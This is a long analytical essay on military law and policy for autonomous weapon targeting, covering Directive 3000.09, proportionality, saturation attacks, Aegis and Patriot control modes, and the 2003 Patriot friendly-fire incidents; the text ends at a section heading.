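# Military Necessity, Collateral Damage and Friendly Fire When Targeting Is Left to Automated Systems

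## What a commander hands over and which rules bind the choice

On many warships, a captain under missile attack can switch the defences to a mode in which they pick targets and fire without a person approving each shot. The US Navy has had such a weapon since 1980, the Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that protects a ship against missiles and aircraft at close range. According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a person normally controls the gun. When more threats come in than a person can track and engage, the operator turns on an automatic mode to engage them faster than a human could.

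The captain gains speed but gives up the chance to look at each contact before the gun fires at it. A radar contact may be a missile, an airliner or the ship's own helicopter returning. Commanders of air-defence batteries on land face the same choice, as do those who launch missiles or drones that search for their own targets. Whether they should hand the decision to fire to a machine depends on how much time they have, how often the machine errs and who else is nearby. It also depends on the law of war and their own government's weapons policy, which together determine whose deaths count in which calculation.

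### Who picks the target

Much of the debate uses the definition in Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The rewritten version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 definition had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, noted the removal of "human", but also that the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change probably matters little.

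Activation is the moment when a commander switches on automatic engagement or launches a weapon that will choose its own target. People's role after activation varies.

With some weapons, a person must choose or approve each target before anything fires. Officers and engineers call this having a human "in the loop". The Department of Defense classes these weapons as semi-autonomous, even if software finds, tracks and ranks the targets and times the shot. Other weapons engage targets unless the person watching stops them, which is called having a human "on the loop". The department calls these operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and Phalanx in automatic mode is an example. A third kind cannot be stopped after launch. Horowitz imagines a pilot launching an air-to-air missile where communications do not work. The missile turns on its seeker, uses image-recognition software to find an aircraft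 and destroys it. The directive classes both this kind and the operator-supervised kind as autonomous.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on what its crew know and intend when they fire it. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew use it so that the only targets likely to be in the seeker's view are the ones they chose. They may choose a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a type, such as every tank of a given model. The same missile is therefore semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a column they have located, and autonomous when they fire it into a valley to hit whatever tank of that model it meets. Perhaps unsurprisingly, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means.

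The captain therefore hands over the selection of particular targets. A person still decides whether to activate the weapon and can stop it if it is supervised.

### Four legal principles

The law of war binds that decision through the principles of military necessity, distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. The fullest treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks broadly, as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so a captain who shoots at an incoming aircraft is attacking it.

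Military necessity permits the force needed to defeat the enemy, unless the law of war forbids it. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct fire only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Article 51 prohibits both attacks on civilians as such and indiscriminate attacks, such as those using a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

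The proportionality rule, also in article 51, covers civilians whom the attacker does not aim at but expects to hit. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, a court judges the attack by what the attacker could have expected beforehand. The actual casualties are at most evidence of that.

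Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If nobody can recall the weapon, the crew cannot call off the attack after launch, so the checks before launch matter more. For fighting at sea and in the air, the article requires "all reasonable precautions", and the Protocol leaves much of the older law of naval warfare in place. For a captain far from any coast, most of these duties therefore come from customary law, in broadly similar form.

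These rules still bind a commander when the situation is desperate. Some German jurists before the First World War held that extreme necessity released an army from the laws of war. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the idea in 1948, in the Hostages case against German generals who had served in the Balkans and Norway. The people who wrote the rules had already allowed for necessity. Proportionality, for example, lets a commander kill some civilians, so a commander who invokes necessity to escape that rule counts it twice. As early as 1863, the code that Francis Lieber drafted for the Union army limited military necessity to measures that were lawful as well as indispensable.

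Urgency still matters, but only as a factor within the tests themselves. The danger to the ship makes the advantage of shooting down a missile very large. It also limits which precautions are feasible, since a crew with twenty seconds cannot make the checks that a crew with ten minutes could. But if the captain had all morning to study the civilian air routes and choose the settings, those precautions were feasible, and having only twenty seconds later does not excuse the failure to take them.

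### The reasonable commander

Courts and military lawyers apply these tests from the position of a reasonable commander. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The Hostages tribunal had earlier applied similar reasoning to General Lothar Rendulic, who laid waste to northern Norway during the retreat of 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real given the information he had.

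The standard protects honest error, but "available information" must include what the commander knows, or could easily have learned, about the weapon, such as how it performed in tests, which objects it confuses and how it behaves under jamming. A captain who activates automatic fire does not yet know the individual targets, so a reasonable commander in that position must judge the full range of engagements the weapon might carry out before someone switches it off. A captain who has never asked how often the weapon misidentifies aircraft is not well informed.

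### Civilians and friendly forces do not stand on the same footing

Article 51 lists the harms that count against an attack when judging proportionality: loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects. The list does not include deaths among the attacker's own soldiers. When an attack on a lawful target kills some of them, the law of war does not treat their deaths as collateral damage, and no treaty rule sets a point at which those deaths become excessive. A commander may lawfully order an attack that will probably kill many of his own troops.

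Rules other than proportionality protect friendly forces. Commanders owe a duty of care to their forces under national military law, rules of engagement limit when a unit may fire, and weapons policy keeps unsafe systems out of service. In 2002, the American pilot Harry Schmidt bombed Canadian soldiers who were on a night exercise near Kandahar, killing four. The US Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and docked his pay. The case was decided on his duty as an officer and did not involve proportionality.

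When a ship shoots down an airliner that its crew took for a bomber, the deaths are not collateral damage in the legal sense, although people call them that. The airliner was itself the target, so the deaths were not incidental to an attack on a military objective.

| What happens | What governs it |
|---|---|
| Debris from a missile that the ship shot down kills civilians on shore | Proportionality, and precautions to reduce the harm |
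| The crew or the machine takes an airliner for a bomber | Distinction, and the duty to verify the target |
| The machine labels a friendly aircraft hostile and fires | Command duty, rules of engagement, weapons policy |
| Fire at a lawful target also kills friendly troops nearby | The same rules as for the friendly aircraft |

A commander therefore cannot simply add civilian and friendly deaths together and compare the total with the ship. The sum may be a useful guide to prudence, but it is the wrong legal test because a low risk to friendly aircraft does not make excessive civilian harm lawful.

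States and scholars disagree on whether the safety of one's own force may still count on the other side of the comparison, as part of the military advantage. Australia and New Zealand declared on joining the Protocol that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces, and the United States takes a similar view. Critics answer that a "concrete and direct" advantage has to come from hitting the target. If the attacker's safety counted at full weight, a commander could bomb from a safer distance, kill more civilians and cite the pilots' safety as justification. These critics would consider the safety of troops when deciding which precautions are feasible, but not when assessing the military advantage.

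A ship's defence avoids most of this disagreement, because on any reading the concrete and direct advantage is destroying the missile that is about to hit the ship. The disagreement returns when the captain must choose between manual fire, which puts the crew at somewhat more risk, and automatic fire, which puts passing civilians at somewhat more risk. Treating the crew's extra safety as a question of feasible precautions seems to fit article 57 better, but on either view the captain must weigh the two risks, and no treaty gives numbers for doing so.

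### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

Directive 3000.09 uses one term, "unintended engagement", for attacks on both friendly forces and civilians. The term means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. It covers both a shot at a friendly helicopter and a shot at an airliner.

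The Department of Defense's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its display and switch functions on and off. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised defences of ships and bases against saturation attacks. Human Rights Watch criticises, among other features, the deputy secretary's power to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

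Designers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive's glossary defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable, because a weapon could reach the lowest risk by never firing, but it would then protect nobody. However, the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. Officials set the minimum thresholds, and they can approve a weapon that will occasionally fire on friendly forces if they accept the rate.

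The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people, including some senior officers, believe it does. The phrase appears nowhere in the text, and Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, reports that the omission was deliberate. He says human judgment can come earlier, when a commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile or switches the gun to automatic. Horowitz wants the military to adopt such weapons faster and so has a reason to stress how much the policy allows, but the text supports his reading. He identifies one actual human-in-the-loop requirement, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, for decisions on nuclear weapons.

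How much judgment is "appropriate" remains open. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The panel's bill would add some specifics, including human supervision, a way to end an engagement and records of how the system selected its targets. Allies have not been more exact. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Horowitz's own rule of thumb, which is sensible but not part of the directive, is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and easier against ships and aircraft than against individual people.

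### Whether the 2023 text still stands

The directive may have changed since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the defense secretary's newer title) 90 days to update it and ordered a yearly review. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Washington privacy group EPIC, dates the order to 5 June, which puts the deadline at about 3 September. News searches turned up no reissued directive, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon does not always announce such changes. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without public disclosure, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring",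 which would move people from approving actions to watching them. A Pentagon official nevertheless told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

Practice can also fall short of the rules in force. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage and not all were weapons. Still, the reasonable commander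 relies on this kind of testing and monitoring to know what the machine will do.

Commanders are also under pressure to act quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants lawyers to review such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. His department said the memorandum does not change the existing rules on operational use.

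## When many close attackers argue for automatic fire

The time a crew has to decide depends mostly on how far away it detects an attacker and how fast the attacker flies. Distance divided by speed gives the time to impact, but the defender's own missile needs part of that time to reach the attacker. The rest is the time budget, the seconds between detecting a threat and the last moment the crew can launch a shot that stops it.

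### The time budget

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves so that the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. Engineers estimate the range in kilometres at which a radar can first detect a target as 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. The formula allows for the slight bending of radar waves around the Earth's curve. For a radar 16 metres up and a missile at 4 metres, the range is about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 82 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in about 27.

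If a person needs 15 seconds to judge each missile and approve a shot, a crew handling several simultaneous missiles one at a time can decide on five of the slower ones or one of the faster ones. These are upper limits because they assume that the radar detects each missile the instant it clears the horizon, and they exclude the interceptor's flight time. If the ship must stop each missile at least 2 kilometres away, using an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second, the time available for decisions falls to about 73 seconds for the slower missiles and 23 for the faster ones. The crew can then decide on four slower missiles or one faster one, with no time for another shot if the last one misses.

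Fifteen seconds is a guess, but the Red Sea campaign suggests it is plausible. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, the transcript of a CBS broadcast from February 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper says that a destroyer captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS Mason, says his crew sees such missiles when they are one to two minutes away. Most of that time therefore seems to go to other steps, such as working out where the missile is heading and getting an interceptor to it.

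Cooper described the time captains have, which may be less than they need. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides with rough timings, allows the crew of a Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile battery, 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch and identify the target. If a decision took a full minute, the ship's crew in the example would have time to decide about one slow missile but not a fast one.

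### When attackers arrive faster than decisions

A saturation attack presents more simultaneous threats than the defenders can handle one by one, though the missiles need not all appear at the same instant. If a crew takes 15 seconds over each decision and a new missile clears the horizon every six seconds, the crew falls nine seconds further behind with each one. Even ignoring the interceptor's flight time, the ninth missile would reach the ship before the crew had decided on it if the missiles were slow, and the third would if they were fast. A missile that gets through is called a leaker.

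A better radar does not reduce the backlog of targets waiting for a person to review them. The Aegis radar on American cruisers and destroyers can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A person spending 15 seconds on each target would need 25 minutes to review 100.

The Navy built Aegis to defend aircraft carriers against large raids of Soviet cruise missiles. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the system's missile-defence programme, explains in *Maritime Security Dialogue*, an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, that Soviet ships and bombers could launch these raids almost simultaneously. The Navy knew that its weapons of the 1950s and 1960s could not cope, so its engineers made fast reaction a basic requirement of the design, which led to automation.

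The case for automatic fire against many close attackers also depends on the defender's firepower, because automatic fire removes only the wait for a decision. A ship with eight interceptors can stop at most eight missiles, however quickly it fires them.

### How Aegis and Patriot divide the work

Crews choose a control mode that determines which steps of an engagement the machine takes alone and which need a person. Druggan describes four modes on Aegis. In manual, people do everything. In semi-automatic, the system suggests actions. In automatic, it carries the process up to the point of firing and in some cases fires. In "auto special", which crews use only in certain situations, the system is fully automatic. In every mode, the crew can use a switch to enable or block missile launches.

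The commander's preset conditions determine which contacts the system may engage. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a Navy commander at the Naval War College, describes these conditions as if-then rules, called doctrine statements, that operators load into the system. The rules apply to tracks, which are radar contacts that the system follows and labels as friendly, hostile or unknown. A rule can use a track's position, altitude, course and speed, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. It can also use the track's response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer to identify themselves.

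A captain might, to use invented numbers, permit automatic fire only at air tracks that are flying towards the ship at an altitude below 30 metres, faster than 250 metres per second, and without a friendly IFF reply. Crews write these rules before deployment, for the threats they expect, and should update them when the ship moves to another region. The captain may therefore have decided weeks before a missile appears whether the system can fire at it without further approval.

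Montgomery reports that in practice the Navy deliberately puts a human step before firing, and Druggan holds the captain accountable for any weapon that leaves the ship. Some of this caution comes from operators' distrust, which Montgomery attributes partly to their not understanding how doctrine statements interact. That is a problem for a captain who has to judge in advance what the weapon will do.

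Patriot crews have a simpler choice between two engagement modes. According to the Army manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software works out which tracks are hostile and threatening, and in what order to engage them. It then either waits for an operator's command or engages on its own while the operator can override it. Bertuccelli calls these modes "management by consent" and "management by exception". Crews set identification to automatic or manual separately, so they can let the computer label aircraft while keeping the decision to fire.

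The Army has been more willing than the Navy to let its system fire automatically. Montgomery attributes this partly to Patriot's narrower job of defending a place on the ground against a known threat, and partly to the Navy's fear of what a stray missile could start. After Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, commanders there told crews to stop using the fully automatic modes.

### The saturation exception

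Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 exempts some weapons of this kind from the senior review it otherwise requires. The exemption covers weapons that select and engage targets in local defence "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". Either type of attack is enough, so a weapon meant to stop one very fast missile qualifies, as does one meant to stop fifty slow ones. The directive does not specify how short the time must be or how many attackers there must be.

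It also requires an operator to supervise the weapon. The weapon may select only materiel targets, such as missiles and drones, so it may not select people. It must defend either an installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship, with people on board. The weapon can be elsewhere and protect the ship or base over a network, so "local" describes what it defends more than where it is.

Limiting the system to materiel targets protects people less than it may appear to, because an airliner is also materiel. The people inside depend on the system to identify it correctly.

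Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and crewless vessels against materiel targets. It does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. A crewless boat's defences can therefore be exempted from review under looser conditions than a destroyer's. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for automatic fire, that it saves the crew.

Officials apply both exemptions while developing and buying the weapon, and should document that its intended use qualifies. The exemptions don't cover when a captain should activate it. The directive's testing requirements still apply, and whoever switches it on must still follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

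### Closeness also raises the risk

When attackers are close, a defender has less time to respond, and friendly forces and civilians are in the same space as the attackers. A destroyer near a coast may have to distinguish an incoming missile from airliners overhead, its own returning helicopter and allied fighters crossing its path, so it must identify more objects in less time.

Robert Work, who was deputy secretary of defense under Barack Obama and Donald Trump, supports weapons with autonomous functions. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he says designers gave Patriot and Aegis automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm their operators, but that a quick return to human control is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. Friendly fire can also happen under human control, as it did in 2024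 when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter returning to its carrier.

Even a correct shot can hurt people if the target is close enough. Fakti's *UAE registers 186 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles fired at country* quotes a spokesman for the United Arab Emirates' defence ministry early in the 2026 Iran war, who said falling debris from interceptions had caused most of the damage and injuries there. Intercepting the missiles still makes sense, since an intact warhead would usually do more harm than the debris, but the risk from debris is a reason to intercept them further out, preferably over water.

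Ground troops face an older version of the choice when they are about to be overrun and may need artillery or air strikes so close to their own position that the fire could hit them. American forces call this "danger close". For air-delivered weapons, the US joint handbook on fire support, JFIRE, defines the threshold as the distance at which a friendly soldier has a 0.1 percent chance of incapacitation, meaning that the blast or fragments would leave the soldier unable to function in an assault within five minutes. For artillery and mortars, the traditional threshold is 600 metres.

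A strike inside the 0.1 percent line is allowed if the ground commander explicitly accepts the risk. For an air strike, he also passes his initials to the aircrew as a record. If thirty soldiers were all exactly on the line and their risks were independent, the strike would have about a 3 percent chance of incapacitating at least one of them. A platoon that expects to be overrun would presumably accept that risk.

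A captain who activates automatic fire makes a similar trade-off, but without a published threshold. The danger-close figure would be unsuitable because it measures how far a weapon's effects spread around the intended target, whereas the main worry with automatic fire is that the weapon will fire at the wrong target. A comparable figure would be the chance of hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft during, say, an hour in automatic mode. It would depend on both the system and the number of such aircraft passing by.

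The two cases also differ morally, because the ground commander accepts a risk to his own soldiers, and often to himself, to save them, while a captain accepts a risk to airline passengers, who gain nothing from the ship's survival and have no say.

### What crews have faced

Recent campaigns give some idea of how often crews meet the conditions that favour automatic fire. Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. By February 2024, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, they had targeted at least 45 ships, the US Navy had fired about 100 Standard surface-to-air missiles, and more than 95 drones and missiles had been shot down. TWZ's *Carrier Captain In Combat* reports that one carrier group fired nearly 800 missiles and other munitions during its deployment, but that total includes strikes on land, so it overstates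 the defensive fire.

Individual ships could come under repeated attack without being saturated. Task & Purpose reports that the destroyer USS Carney dealt with twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over 10 hours, an average of one every 43 minutes. The clearest case for automatic fire in this campaign involved a single cruise missile. It came within a mile of another destroyer, about five seconds away at 300 metres per second, before the ship shot it down with its close-in gun.

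The Iran war brought far larger numbers. The Emirati defence ministry counted 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and 541 drones in the first two days, from 28 February, according to Business Today's *US Israel Iran War* (2026). The Media Line's *UAE Tallies 189 Ballistic Missiles and 941 Drones Since Iran's Retaliation Began* reports another 129 drones on 4 March. By the end of the first week, 74 drones and two ballistic missiles had come down on Emirati territory, about 6 percent of the drones and 1 percent of the ballistic missiles, according to Kurdistan24's *UAE Says Iran Has Launched 205 Missiles and 1,184 Drones*. Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026) reports that by June the Gulf states together claimed to have intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones.

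These figures come from the defending governments, which have an interest in looking well protected. They are also poor evidence of saturation, which depends on how many attackers reach one crew at once. The first two days' total averages about 15 attackers an hour across the whole country. If one had arrived every four minutes, a single crew taking 15 seconds per decision could have kept up. Thirty arriving together every two hours would give the same total but could overwhelm that crew. The ministry's totals do not distinguish between these patterns or show which control modes the crews used.

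Most of the attackers were drones, which can be slow. A drone that cruises at 50 metres per second and appears on radar only 10 kilometres away gives the crew 200 seconds, enough for thirteen decisions. Large numbers of drones can tire a crew and empty its launchers, but they put the crew under less time pressure for each decision than a few supersonic missiles would.

Hostile density, the number of attackers in a given space and time, also changed greatly during the war. On 18 August, Ynet's *UAE says 2 Iranian ballistic missiles triggered alerts, both landed in water* (2026) reported only two missiles. By then, a crew with good reason to use automatic fire on the first weekend could no longer have justified it by the number of attackers.

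### Whether the need was avoidable

A captain with 27 seconds left may have no alternative to automatic fire. But military necessity is a claim about what the defence needed, and someone may have had alternatives earlier. The most obvious is to see the missile sooner. The horizon formula shows how much that would help against a missile flying at 4 metres:

| Height of radar | Range at first sight | Time at 300 m/s | Time at 900 m/s |
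|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 25 km | 82 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 32 m | 32 km | 105 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 3,000 m | 234 km | 13 minutes | 4 minutes 20 seconds |

Doubling the height of the mast helps the crew very little, because range grows only with the square root of height. A radar on an aircraft can see much farther, if it is powerful enough to pick out a small missile at that distance. Druggan says that ships running the Baseline 9 version of Aegis can use data from another sensor to fire over the horizon at missiles their own radar cannot see. The data arrive with extra delay and position error, and the aircraft has to be in the air when the attack comes. An enemy may also jam the link or shoot the aircraft down. But if a ship goes without such cover when it is available, the claim that the ship needed automatic fire is weaker.

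Earlier detection also allows a layered defence, in which the ship starts shooting at long range and thins the raid as it approaches. If people approve the long-range shots and these stop sixteen of twenty slow missiles, the inner defences face four, few enough for the crew in the earlier example to decide on each one. Automatic fire would then be held in reserve for raids that the outer layers failed to thin.

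Decoys and jamming can reduce the need further, since most anti-ship missiles have a seeker that the ship can try to deceive. But a deceived missile can hit bystanders instead. In the Falklands War of 1982, British warships used clouds of metal strips to decoy two Argentine Exocet missiles, which then hit the merchant ship Atlantic Conveyor and killed twelve people.

A crew can also save time without giving up the choice of targets. The calculation above assumes that a person approves every missile separately, but a captain who sees ten tracks approaching in formation could approve the whole group at once and leave the machine to schedule the shots. Under the Pentagon's definitions this would still be semi-autonomous, because a person chose the group. Saturation is therefore a stronger argument against approving shots one at a time than for letting the machine choose targets. Group approval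 fails when attackers come from several directions, mix with other traffic or keep appearing after the captain has decided.

It is harder to judge what posture a ship should adopt. Montgomery opens with a fictional destroyer sailing within 12 nautical miles of a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. The crew has set the launch switch to off and Aegis to wait for an operator's permission, as is normal in peacetime. The ship fires too late, and its interceptors are only beginning to climb when supersonic missiles hit it. Montgomery uses the story to argue that the Navy relies too heavily on human reaction time. But the ship was there to make a political point, and Montgomery also warns that an accidental launch in such waters could look like an American attack on China. A route further out would have reduced both dangers, but it would have meant giving up the mission.

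The law of war does not generally require a captain to retreat instead of defending the ship, and some missions require ships to operate close to possible attackers. Ships protecting trade through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea have to work in a passage about 20 miles wide. The admiral or government that sends them there has chosen to give them little time to respond, and should be responsible for providing the aircraft, escorts and interceptors that would give them more.

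Automatic fire still has a good claim to necessity against fast missiles that appear late. Such missiles are also relatively easy to describe in advance, since no airliner flies 4 metres above the sea at 900 metres per second. The case is weaker for slow drones, which leave the crew more time and can resemble light aircraft or helicopters. But with fast missiles, 27 seconds may be too short for a crew to recognise the attack and switch modes, so the captain may have to activate automatic fire beforehand, while most or all of the aircraft on the radar are harmless.

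## How the ratio of friends to enemies sets the risk of friendly fire

A machine that very rarely mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy can still hit friends in a large share of its engagements if thousands of friendly aircraft fly for every enemy that attacks. This happened to Patriot during the American-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which gives the US defense secretary independent advice, reviewed the system's performance after the war. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and probably stopped every one. They also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a separate incident, an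 American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a British Tornado with a crew of two, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew launched an interceptor, which hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just as the aircraft began its descent.

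Patriot's computer identifies missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, so a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

IFF should have prevented the mistake. An interrogator sends a query, and the aircraft's transponder replies automatically. IFF has several modes, which can run in parallel. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used the unencrypted Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but its crew had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault.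 Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any queries during the mission. They thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. Without a warning, the aircrew would not have known to follow the procedures for flying home with a failed transponder.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew therefore reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry concluded that, with that picture, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

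According to the inquiry's summary, a person decided to launch. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but in the summary "autonomous" means that the battery was working alone, not that it fired automatically. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), a US Army psychologist, gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. They may have counted from different moments, but the British figure comes from the inquiry itself, which had witness statements from both countries.

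If the crew did have a minute, waiting might have been enough, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but concluded that the rules were too weak to prevent this kind of mistake.

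### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and destroyed the radar dish without injuring anyone, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003). The Defense Science Board says the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". UPI (2003) cites a press report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode. Other pilots were nervous too. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history of the air war that describes aircrews dropping chaff, manoeuvring hard and calling controllers to get Patriots to break their lock. A mistaken attack on a friendly aircraft can therefore lead to mistaken attacks on friendly batteries.

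After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before Patriot fired. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that they had crews put their launchers on standby while leaving the computer in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings on the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala when a Patriot battery reported one of them as an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command centre labelled its path a missile track. A second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it and the troops it was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was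 real. Two interceptors destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because similar radars running similar software can make the same mistake. A nearby Patriot may even have helped create the false track that it appeared to confirm. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests that two similar radars tracking one target in the same operating mode can generate a "ghost" missile. Postol calls this a guess, but Hawley also says that the Army later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference in the radar.

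Accounts differ on how the launch happened. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the battery should prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC story reposted by NBC News Clone, quotes Central Command as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and violated procedures in doing so. That wording fits Hawley's version better, as does *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), in which a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion cites unnamed Army sources who describe an automated launch. It seems, then, that a person caused the launch without intending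 to authorise it. The commanders had introduced the standby arrangement as a safeguard, but it meant that an order to prepare led to a launch.

It is also unclear what the interceptors were aimed at. Central Command says that the crews mistook the aircraft for a missile. In Hawley's later account, an interceptor was fired at a false track with nothing at its position, then switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If he is right, a working transponder might not have saved White, since there was nothing at the false position to answer a query. The question may never be settled because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

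His sources add that a battery about 100 miles further south saw the symbol for the other F/A-18, the lead aircraft, change to a missile as well. That crew had orders to launch. But it was further from the apparent threat and had more time, so its officers waited to check the flight data, and the lead pilot survived.

### How a tiny error rate becomes a large share

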